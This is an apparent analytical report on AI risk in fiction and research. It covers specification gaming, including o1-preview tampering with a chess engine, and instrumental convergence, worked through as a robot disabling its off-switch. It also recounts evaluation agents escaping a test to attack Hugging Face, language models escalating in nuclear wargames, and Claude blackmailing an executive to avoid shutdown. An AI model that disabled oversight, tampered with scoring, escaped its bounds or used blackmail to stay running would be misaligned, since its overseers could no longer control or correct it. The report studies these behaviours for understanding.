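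Researchers have not settled why narrow training can cause misalignment. According to Domingues and colleagues, some think it strengthens a misaligned persona already present in the model, while others attribute the misalignment to the intentions implied by the data or to the training process itself. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical, because it reproduced the misalignment but found it sensitive to minor details of the data. A few good examples seemed to correct the models almost at once, but differences in the length of the answers explained most of the improvement.

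The finding is still a problem for anyone who wants to build a machine like Golem. The American designers chose a list of values and expected each one to stay fixed. In real models, changing one kind of behavior can alter others that nobody was monitoring. Domingues and colleagues also report that some supposed fixes only hide the problem, so a model passes the standard tests but misbehaves later when something in the context triggers it.

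### Winning the wrong way

The second claim, that a machine can keep its goal and still defeat its designers' purpose, is well supported. Researchers call it **specification gaming** when an AI system satisfies the wording of its instructions without doing what its designers meant.

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described a well-known example in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). They trained a program to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress towards the finish, and the program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. The boat circled there, hitting the targets, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, but the program scored on average about 20 per cent more than human players. Its training rewarded only points, so the program did what it was trained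 to do.

Language models can find loopholes that depend on understanding how a task is set up. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research told models to beat Stockfish at chess and gave them access to the computer that ran the game. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in 37 per cent of its attempts, without anyone suggesting it. It was a much weaker player than Stockfish, so it had little chance of winning without cheating. AlphaZero couldn't have cheated like this, because it dealt only with positions and moves on the board. o1-preview had learned that a chess program is software running on a computer, which gave it more ways to win.

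Samuel's reply to Wiener applies to both cases, since each machine did what its programmers' instructions rewarded. But neither group of programmers had ruled out the loophole its machine used. To rule out every bad way of winning, a designer has to think of them all first, and that becomes harder as the machine gets better at finding them.

### Why many goals lead to the same behaviour

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that, unless their designers prevented it, sufficiently advanced AI systems with very different goals would all tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, improve their own abilities and resist changes to their goals. Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and called it the instrumental convergence thesis. "Instrumental" means that a system does these things to achieve its other goals.

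Suppose a hospital robot finishes its meal round 90 per cent of the time if nobody interferes, and there is a 20 per cent chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes. Its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent. If it disables the switch, the chance rises to 90 per cent. The calculation would be the same if the robot delivered missiles. If its only goal is to make its deliveries, and it is clever enough to work this out, it has a reason to disable the switch even though it isn't afraid of anything.

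The designers could add a penalty for touching the switch, but the robot might then score better by persuading a porter to disable the switch. Colossus's builders would have faced the same problem if they had forbidden it to attack North America and it had let Guardian do so. A robot that plans only as far as the next corridor won't protect its switch, so the argument applies best to machines that plan well ahead. The argument also depends on the machine's goal, since Bomb 20, for example, has to survive only until it can explode.

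Skynet's attack in *Terminator 2* fits Omohundro's argument fairly well, because its operators try to shut it down and it removes them. AM's hatred doesn't fit it at all. Amnon Eden, who led a British think tank on AI, uses this difference to separate serious arguments from films. His report for policymakers, *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), says that nearly all the serious accounts locate the danger in indifference and reject the idea that human malice would somehow arise in a machine. CelestAI turning forests into computers illustrates indifference better than any Terminator does.

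### The agents that left their test

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation went outside its bounds and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than steal the answers.

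If METR is right, the agents were still concerned with the evaluation but pursued it by means their operators hadn't authorised, which is closer to keeping a goal than replacing it. Like o1-preview when playing chess, they treated the scoring system as part of the problem. However, METR had to infer their motives from their actions and writing, and a language model's written reasoning doesn't always show what produced its behaviour.

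The incident also supports what Wiener said about speed. The makers of Colossus and Guardian can at least see that the two machines are talking to each other. According to OpenAI's report, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, but the company didn't work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

None of this is evidence that the agents were conscious. A system can act outside its permitted scope if it has enough agency to choose steps towards a goal and its boundary fails to stop it. The program that steered the burning boat in *CoastRunners* also did something its designers never intended, and hardly anyone would say it was conscious.

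### Would a cleverer machine lose interest?

Golem XIV refuses to plan wars because it has become too intelligent to care about them, and Lem's Professor Hyssen tells the court that no machine that intelligent could be a slave. In contrast, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. One of his examples in *The Superintelligent Will* is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

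Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Intelligence in this sense helps the sand-counter count but can't lead it to conclude that counting sand is silly. The philosopher David Hume had already argued in the eighteenth century that reason alone can't give anyone a purpose. Bostrom allows for a few exceptions, such as a machine whose overriding goal is to be stupid, since it wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

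Human experience offers little support for Hyssen's claim. John von Neumann, whom many colleagues considered the cleverest person they had met, advised the American government on nuclear weapons for years and showed no sign of finding the work beneath him.

Instrumental convergence makes Golem's refusal even harder to explain. If Golem's goal was American supremacy, it should have checked every change to its own mind and rejected any that put that goal at risk. Instead, it turned itself into a machine that didn't care about America. One explanation is that Golem couldn't foresee what it would want after crossing a zone of silence. Another is that its designers never gave it the goal, only an urge to obey that it regarded as a nuisance.

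The oldest objection to the orthogonality thesis is that some goals are irrational. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will come on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild discomfort on a Wednesday, and he can't give a reason. Parfit thought this preference irrational, even if the man reasons perfectly about how to satisfy it. If he was right, a good enough reasoner might drop arbitrary goals, and putting one country above all others is arguably as arbitrary as caring about the day of the week.

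Bostrom can reply that such a machine would be irrational in Parfit's sense and still dangerous, because it would plan just as well. That reply works up to a point, but it raises a problem that Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon identified in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022). They argue that the usual case for the danger of superintelligence relies on two meanings of "intelligence". The claim that machines will overtake people at everything refers to general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on goals, but the claim that such a machine could have any goal at all refers only to skill at achieving goals. A machine that couldn't consider whether its goal made sense would lack an ability people have, so it wouldn't have overtaken them at everything.

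This is the best objection to how people use the thesis, but it isn't enough to defend Hyssen, because a machine that can reflect on its goal may still decide to keep it.

A stronger case for Lem starts from the fact that an agent's goals depend on its picture of the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc asked what should happen to an agent's goal when the agent adopts a better model of the world that doesn't contain the things the goal refers to. Someone who has sworn to please the god of thunder faces this problem when he learns that lightning is electricity. "American supremacy" may have made sense to Golem VI but very little to Golem XIV, whose picture of the world no longer had nations as an important part. Golem XIV could then have lost the goal without ever deciding to give it up. This doesn't refute the thesis, because another machine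 might translate the old goal into its new terms, but designers couldn't count on that.

The thesis is also only about what is possible, not which goals a given kind of training will produce. Betley's experiment suggests that values in language models are linked, so a designer may not be able to get a particular combination of ability and goal.

### Language models as nuclear leaders

Several recent studies have given language models something like Golem's job. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an action and then privately chose the action it would take, which could be different. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.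 The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident.

At least one side made nuclear threats or gestures in every game. The table shows how often each model went further, as a share of the games it played.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened an all-out nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
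| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because of a simulated accident, though it had already chosen to escalate close to that level. Gemini reached it once, by deliberate choice. Eight of the options ranged from a minimal concession to surrender, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing badly.

GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive when a scenario had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, compared with 17 per cent of games without one. It won 75 per cent of its games with a deadline, but lost to both rivals without one. Payne concludes that a model that looks safe under one set of conditions may be dangerous under another, though he acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways.

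The rules of the game probably encouraged some of the aggression. Every game had a winner, even if it ended in all-out nuclear war, so the models could not have learned, as WOPR does in *WarGames*, that nobody wins a nuclear war. Wiener's worry about a war machine that learns from a bad rule for victory also applies to the people who design these simulations.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to make a single decision as adviser to a nuclear power. The power was in the last round of a struggle with a country that had no nuclear weapons and couldn't retaliate. Launching guaranteed victory, and the instructions didn't mention morality or civilians. When Touchent asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, several models refused to answer, Claude Sonnet in particular. When the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game,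 all nine models played the game.

When the model's side was already certain to win, four of the nine models launched every time in English. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of its runs. The larger Claude Opus 4.6 never did, though it launched 90 per cent of the time when it would otherwise have lost. Unlike WOPR, which couldn't tell a game from a real war, these models treated the two very differently. That difference offers little protection if someone can describe a real war to them as a game.

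Their restraint also depended on language. Sonnet's launch rate fell from 40 per cent to zero in Japanese. In another test, Touchent kept the instructions in English but told Sonnet which language to reason in. Its launch rate was 93 per cent when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent in Japanese. When reasoning in Japanese, it often mentioned the moral consequences of a strike or the lives it would take. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about the atomic bombings may explain the difference, but he couldn't examine the models' training data.

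The models tested in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), appear less aggressive. Eight models gave about 380,000 multiple-choice answers to 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8 to 23 per cent across models, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it also chose not to escalate at all more often than any other model. Outright refusals were extremely rare.

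The length of Payne's games explains part of the difference. If a model used nuclear weapons in 2 per cent of its decisions, and each decision were independent, it would use them at least once in about 26 per cent of 15-turn games (1 − 0.98¹⁵). The rates in Payne's games were far higher, so the contest itself, with an opponent who kept escalating, must account for much of the rest.

None of the three studies found a machine that had outgrown war. Payne's models readily engaged in strategy, which is what the Pentagon had wanted from Golem. The refusals Touchent got when he asked directly look a little like Golem's, but the models were probably doing what the companies' safety training had taught them. Restraint did not simply rise with ability, either. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models, launched less often than Sonnet in every English scenario. These results give Bostrom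 only modest support, because none of these models is a superintelligence and Lem's claim is about minds far beyond ours.

### Are we only frightening ourselves?

In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the science writer Amanda Gefter argues that tales of AI with a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models. One of her examples is a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on American television. In his telling, GPT-4 couldn't solve a captcha, one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, so it hired a human online to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it said that it had a vision impairment. Gefter, who went back to the transcripts of the experiment, calls the story wildly misleading. Researchers had set up the whole situation, so although GPT-4 did produce the lie, the episode is poor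 evidence that it would have thought of such a scheme by itself.

Gefter draws on enactivism, the view that minds arise from what living bodies do to stay alive. An animal has to eat or die, so things matter to it, but a language model has nothing comparable at stake. In a passage that MerjaPolvinen (2026) quotes in a post about Gefter's essay, Gefter finds no evidence that today's systems have developed their own desires or goals, and writes that "The stories we hear are just stories or, more to the point, marketing copy."

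Others have reached similar conclusions for different reasons. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry suspects that people who predict what a superintelligence would do are projecting the outlook of evolved creatures onto digital systems. In a survey of the field's history, Harvey (2024) argues that AI research has overwhelmingly produced tools with no agency or motivations of their own. Jensen's results offer some support for this view. When the researchers asked a model the same escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases, which is less consistent than one would expect from a machine with a settled plan.

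The roboticist Rodney Brooks objects to how suddenly dangerous AI appears in the stories. *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), by the security expert Bruce Schneier, quotes him as saying that somewhat less intelligent and less belligerent machines would come long before a hostile superintelligence, and merely annoying ones before that. On this view, Skynet's sudden awakening looks unlikely, and the July incident may be the kind of early warning he had in mind. But warnings help only if someone acts on them, which the President in *Colossus* fails to do.

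Gefter published her essay three months before the OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in makes it harder to dismiss every such report as marketing, because Hugging Face disclosed it before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved. But it doesn't refute her main point. METR's main findings can be explained without assuming that the agents had a will to survive or a desire that nobody gave them. Her argument is a strong reason to doubt stories in which a machine acquires a wholly new purpose, such as AM's revenge, but a much weaker reason to doubt *Colossus*, where the machine can do all its damage while pursuing the purpose its makers gave it.

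## Have the stories influenced the public and governments?

Fiction can influence the people who make decisions about AI even when it is a poor guide to the technology. President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* in June 1983, and fifteen months later he signed a directive on computer security. President Joe Biden watched a *Mission: Impossible* film before he signed an order on AI in 2023. Historians can document these events, but not what either president would have done if he had watched a different film. Surveys cover far more people but rarely show where they got their opinions. Experiments can test whether a story has an effect, but researchers have run few on this kind of story.

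### Reagan's question

*WarGames* opened on Friday 3 June 1983, and Reagan watched it at Camp David the next day, according to the Reagan Library's list of films he saw. The journalist Fred Kaplan writes in *Dark Territory* that Reagan kept thinking about it. The following Wednesday he met cabinet members and sixteen members of Congress to discuss missiles and arms talks. He put down his notes, told them the plot and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey told him that the problem was much worse than he thought.

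Vessey had got his answer from Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had once worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Latham then drafted National Security Decision Directive 145, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984). In it, Reagan warned that foreign governments were already exploiting weaknesses in electronic systems and that terrorists and criminals could do the same. He gave the NSA's director authority to look for weaknesses in government computers and approve their security standards. Representative Jack Brooks didn't want a spy agency involved in Americans' daily lives, and Congress passed his bill to take that authority away.

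According to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*, the film is one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy. But officials had been working on the problem for years:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1967 | Willis Ware of RAND warns that someone who breaks into one part of a computer network can roam through the rest |
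| 1977 | President Carter's directive PD-24 sets a policy for protecting telecommunications |
| About 1980 | The NSA sets up a Computer Security Center |
| 8 June 1983 | Reagan asks Vessey about *WarGames* |
| 13 June 1983 | Reagan signs NSDD-97, on telecommunications in wartime |
| 29 August 1983 | A working group meets to rewrite PD-24 |
| 17 September 1984 | Reagan signs NSDD-145, which replaces PD-24 |

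NSDD-97, the White House's *National Security Telecommunications Policy* (1983), must have been nearly finished before Reagan saw *WarGames*. The working group that met in August is better evidence of the film's influence. It produced an early version of NSDD-145, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). In a covering note, a CIA official wrote that a member of the National Security Council's staff had convened the group. The official warned a superior that including computers significantly changed the scope of the old policy. Neither the draft nor the note mentions the film.

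The film could still have made a difference. The group first met less than three months after Reagan's question, and its main change was to extend a telecommunications policy to computers. But Reagan's directive gives another reason for the change, that the two technologies were merging. *Notes on the Evolution of Computer Security Policy in the US Government* (Warner, 2015) also begins its history of computer security policy in 1965, long before the film. The film probably sped up a revision that the government would have made sooner or later, and it may have helped to get computers included.

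Ware, one of the government's own experts, had also helped with the film. Its writers, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, asked him whether a boy could really reach a military computer by telephone. He had helped design software for NORAD, the air defence headquarters in the film, and told them that some officers left a connection open so they could work from home at weekends. Ware had given the same warning in a 1967 paper, but it only annoyed the chief scientist of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, who begged his superior not to burden the project with security. The film brought the warning to the president sixteen years later.

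Reagan's directive deals with break-ins like David Lightman's. It doesn't limit what a computer may decide on its own, and Kaplan thinks Reagan's question to Vessey was also about intruders. *WarGames* seems to have influenced policy on hackers but not on machines like WOPR.

Some writers credit *WarGames* with much more influence. In a 2018 opinion piece in The Washington Times, the writer wonders whether Reagan perhaps had the film in mind when he walked away from an arms agreement that would have required him to give up his missile defence programme, but offers no evidence. Reagan watched more than 300 films as president, so a few were bound to touch on something he later did. He also saw *Short Circuit*, in June 1986, and is not known to have done anything about robots as a result.

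### Biden and the Entity

Biden signed his order on AI on 30 October 2023. That day, Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry*, that the president had watched *Dead Reckoning* at Camp David one weekend with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

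Reed's remark implies that Biden was worried before he saw the film, and the rest of the report supports this. Biden's cabinet discussed AI at two meetings, and so did his council of science advisers. In June 2023, a month before the film opened, he told campaigners in San Francisco to take as long as they needed to explain their concerns. His administration had published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022.

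The order required leading developers to share their safety test results with the government, and it told the Commerce Department to write guidance on labelling AI-generated content. Boak and O'Brien trace Biden's interest in labelling to fakes he had encountered. He had seen false pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard software copy a voice from three seconds of speech. The film may have made the problem of fakes more vivid, since fake voices and video are among the Entity's main weapons, but Boak and O'Brien don't connect any provision of the order to the film.

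Press coverage soon exaggerated the story. Two days after carrying the AP report, Fortune (2023) claimed that the Entity "helped inspire" the order. The A.V. Club ran the headline "Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission: Impossible—Dead Reckoning", although Reed had said almost the opposite. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so anything the film contributed to it was short-lived.

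### The drone that never attacked anyone

At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described an AI drone that had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. A human operator made the final decision on each attack. In his account, the drone had learned in training that destroying sites was the preferred result, so it killed the operator who kept stopping it. When its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using.

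An example with invented numbers shows why a drone might do this. Suppose the drone finds ten sites and gets one point for each site it destroys, but its operator forbids three of the attacks.

| What the drone does | Points for sites | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Kills the operator | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Kills the operator, after the trainers add a penalty | 10 | −5 | 5 |
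| Destroys the tower | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The penalty makes killing the operator a bad choice, but obedience still scores less than destroying the tower.

No such test had taken place. The Society's summary of the talk described "one simulated test", in a passage that Willison (2023) copied to his blog on 1 June. The passage appeared under the heading "Is Skynet here already?", according to Fear of Landing's *Be Nice to Your Drone*. The trade publication Defence Connect, in *Skynet goes rogue*, reported the test as real, and so did general news outlets. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI* reports that the Air Force issued a denial that evening, and that the Society announced the next day that Hamilton had retracted his comments.

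Hamilton later said that he had misspoken and that the drone scenario was a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment", he said in the correction, which Daily Kos reproduced in *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer*. He added that the Air Force wouldn't need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

The Society's wording could have misled journalists even without *The Terminator*. Skynet probably made the story spread further, because editors could use it in a headline that everybody understood. It also made the drone seem more like a rebel than a badly trained machine. The story doesn't appear to have changed any policy, and the Pentagon had already revised its directive on autonomous weapons that January. AI was also in the news for other reasons, including a statement signed on 30 May by many leading researchers and executives that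 compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war.

The retraction may also have misled people. Someone who remembers only that the story was false could conclude that machines don't behave this way, but the boat in *CoastRunners* did something similar.

### What the public expects

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed about 300 works of fiction and nonfiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They identified four hopes, each paired with a fear. For example, people hope that AI will do their work and fear that it will make them redundant. The hope closest to the stories in this report is dominance, meaning military power over others. It is paired with the fear of an uprising, in which the AI turns on the people who built it, as in *Colossus*.

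In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal put all eight ideas to a representative sample of 1,078 people in Britain, because a study of stories can't show how many people believe them. They asked those who had heard of AI which ideas they had come across, how they felt about each one and how likely it was to come true. The last three columns count only people who chose one of the three highest or three lowest scores on a ten-point scale.

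| Idea | Had heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Dominance | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |
| Gratification | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Alienation | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Immortality | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |

Nearly a third of respondents thought an uprising likely, but the survey's wording was only that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us". People can agree with that without expecting a computer to hate them or start a war. Respondents had also heard more about AI taking over human work than about AI taking over the world.

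The answers offer some evidence of fiction's influence. When respondents explained AI in their own words, a quarter mentioned robots, which are far more common in films about AI than in the software most people use. Men had heard of the uprising more often than women, by 48 to 39 per cent, and Cave and colleagues suggest that this may be because publishers and studios long aimed science fiction at boys. But only 14 respondents mentioned fiction, and only two named *The Terminator*. Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, about a robot child who wants his mother to love him, got six mentions.

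The survey also found that 39 per cent of people with lower incomes and less education had heard of the idea of an AI uprising, compared with 47 per cent of everyone else. Cave and colleagues had expected the idea to be well known in the first group, because British tabloids often print a picture of the Terminator beside harmless news about AI. Either the pictures have less effect than critics assume, or people see them without connecting them to AI.

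*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, examined thirty years of articles in *The New York Times*. It found consistently more optimism than pessimism about AI, although fear of losing control of it had grown in the years before the study.

Americans have since become more worried about AI. The Pew Research Center regularly asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in 2022, then jumped to 52 per cent in 2023. In a June 2025 survey of about 5,000 adults, it was 50 per cent, and only 10 per cent were more excited. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a much likelier cause of the jump than *Dead Reckoning*, which opened shortly before the 2023 survey, because Skynet had already been famous for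 decades when people suddenly started using AI themselves.

### Testing the effect of a story

*Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), a survey experiment by Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, found that Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. When the researchers reminded people of the films before asking about the weapons, the link grew stronger among those who had seen the most.

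Young and Carpenter randomly chose which people received the reminders, so their evidence about the effect of the reminders is stronger than their evidence about the effect of years of watching films. People who enjoy science fiction may differ from other people in ways that also affect their views on weapons.

A story can also make a machine less frightening. Martina Mara and Markus Appel, in *Science Fiction Reduces the Eeriness of Android Robots* (2015), introduced 75 people to a humanlike robot after giving them a short story about it, a factual leaflet or nothing to read. Those who read the story found the robot less eerie than the others did. The experiment was small, and a single meeting can't show how long the effect lasts, but the result is a good reason not to assume that science fiction always increases fear.

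Neither experiment measured what people thought about AI before and after they watched a film like *The Terminator*. Even if a film changed their answers that evening, the effect might not last until they next voted or wrote to a politician, because most people see dozens of other films and hundreds of news stories in between.

### The argument about the Terminator

Critics say Terminator pictures teach people to watch for the wrong danger. Cave and colleagues worry that the public will think about "gun-toting killer robots" instead of algorithmic bias, in which software treats some groups unfairly, for example when it decides on loan applications. Many researchers have made similar complaints. In 2017 and 2018, the Royal Society held four workshops on the limits of common AI stories.

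The pictures do give a false idea of how AI might cause harm. Someone who expects a hateful robot would see nothing alarming in a program that collects points in a boat race. The evidence is weaker for the critics' other claim, that fear of a distant catastrophe crowds out concern about present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. With or without those headlines, people worried more about these present harms than about catastrophe. The experiment used headlines instead of films, and it didn't measure how politicians divide their time.

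Campaigners have found the imagery useful. The coalition that formed to ban what diplomats call "lethal autonomous weapons systems" named itself the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The name attracts more attention than the diplomats' term, but it also makes it easier for governments to reply that nobody is building a Terminator.

In 2017 the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of tiny drones that recognise faces and kill the people on a list. Campaigners showed it at a United Nations meeting in Geneva. The drones are not conscious and have no goals of their own, because human beings choose the victims. This makes the film more realistic than stories about conscious machines, but Paul Scharre, who had worked on the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, still found it misleading. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear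 Slaughterbots* (2017), he argued that defences against small drones existed and that terrorists couldn't easily get such weapons in large numbers.

Other people defend *The Terminator* itself. In *AI Risk Is like Terminator; Stop Saying It's Not* (2022), skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to researchers who warn that AI might destroy humanity but insist that this is nothing like the film. The objection is fair as far as the basic plot goes, since Skynet resists being switched off, like the machines these researchers worry about. The pictures that newspapers print resemble those machines much less, because they show a metal skeleton with a gun and leave out the reason for the attack.

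Reagan's meeting is the best evidence that a film can get a real question discussed. Specialists had known about the weakness of military computers since the 1960s, yet the president asked about it only after watching *WarGames*. He asked a general who could consult an expert, and waited a week for the answer. In 2023 several news outlets published Hamilton's story before the Air Force had commented on it. Both stories got attention because they sounded like films, but only Reagan's led to a careful check of the facts.

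### Are the machines only metaphors?

The political scientist Isabella Hermann thinks it is a mistake to look for technical guidance in these stories at all. Her argument in *Artificial Intelligence in Fiction* (2021) goes roughly like this:

1. Science fiction tells dramas to a human audience and doesn't try to forecast technology.
2. A drama needs characters, so writers make AI humanlike or independent, whatever real systems can do.
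3. People who take these characters literally get a false picture of AI.
4. They may then overlook how governments and companies use it to score, manipulate, exploit and watch people.
5. It is better to read fictional AI as a metaphor for human life and politics.

This works very well for some of the machines in this report. AM's hatred makes more sense as an image of what people do to themselves in war than as a prediction about computers. Ares shows how a company might treat soldiers it considers expendable, and Lem compared Golem to a projector for his own views. Hermann's second step also explains why so many of these machines become conscious, because it would be hard to write dialogue for a computer that launched its missiles because of a badly written rule and felt nothing about it.

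The move from the second step to the third is weak, because a story can be a metaphor and still get some of the technology right. The game of noughts and crosses in *WarGames* stands for the futility of nuclear war, but the open telephone line was a real flaw that Ware knew about. *Colossus* is partly about nuclear deterrence, but a reader can learn from its badly chosen instruction without believing in the machine's personality.

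Hermann was writing in 2021, when it was easier to treat independent machines as a dramatic device. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 chose for themselves how to attack a real company, though they didn't need a humanlike character to do it. Her warning still applies to anyone who likens those agents to Skynet, because the investigators didn't find the motive that the film gives Skynet.

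## Do AI models learn to misbehave from these stories?

The stories could influence AI systems more directly than they influence voters or presidents, because language models learn from text that includes them. If that text often shows AI turning on its makers, a model might learn to act the same way. This idea is known as **self-fulfilling misalignment**, after an essay that the AI researcher Alex Turner published in March 2025. It has five steps:

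1. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text that includes novels, scripts and plot summaries about rebellious machines, as well as news and research about dangerous AI.
2. To predict this text well, it has to learn how AI characters usually behave.
3. Further training teaches it to answer as an AI assistant and to be helpful and honest in that role.
4. This training can't cover everything, and in an unfamiliar situation the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining.
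5. If the situation resembles the opening of a story about a threatened AI, the model continues the story, and the AI in it does what such characters usually do.

This can happen even if the model isn't conscious and doesn't want anything. It is also hard to classify as "goal kept" or "goal replaced", because a model that copies a character may have no lasting goal of its own. The explanation seems consistent with Samuel's view that only what has gone into a machine can come out of it.

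### The blackmail test

In 2025 Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 control of the email system at Summit Bridge, a company invented for the test. The model could learn from the emails that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was about to take it offline and was having an affair. The researchers had also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats* reports that the model used blackmail in up to 96 per cent of cases when something threatened its goals or existence. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers and found similar behaviour across the industry, but Anthropic stressed that it had designed the scenarios to force the models to act this way.

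A year later, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to explain the blackmail in *Teaching Claude Why*. They concluded that the main problem was a gap in Anthropic's training, rather than training that had accidentally rewarded this kind of behaviour. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, while the test had the model act by itself and use tools such as email. They think the model took the test for "the beginning of a dramatic story" and did what it expected an AI to do, and that those expectations most likely came from science fiction.

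Part of their evidence comes from a different test, which gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved much more often when the scenario called the AI by a randomly chosen name instead of Claude. This suggests that safety training had improved the character called Claude more than AI characters in general. The test doesn't show where the model's ideas about the other characters came from, and the model misbehaved quite often even under its own name.

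Kutasov and colleagues also had a language model write stories about AIs that follow Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out Claude's principles. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. After they trained a model on 14 million tokens of these stories, roughly a hundred novels' worth, it misbehaved significantly less in the tests. In a larger experiment that combined stories with documents about the constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

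The stories seem to have contributed to that result. Adding about 12,000 of them to the documents cut the rates of blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3, compared with the documents alone. Many of the stories described an AI having an ordinary but difficult conversation, with a narrator explaining how the AI set boundaries or stayed calm. The researchers don't know whether this emphasis on mental health mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

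Training on stories about well-behaved AI can reduce blackmail even if stories about misbehaving AI didn't cause it. Anthropic's most efficient remedy was a set of conversations, with no stories, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. On three tests, including blackmail, training on just 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced the average rate of misconduct from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent. Training on ten times as many tokens of examples in which an AI simply refused to misbehave in similar tests reduced it only to 15 per cent.

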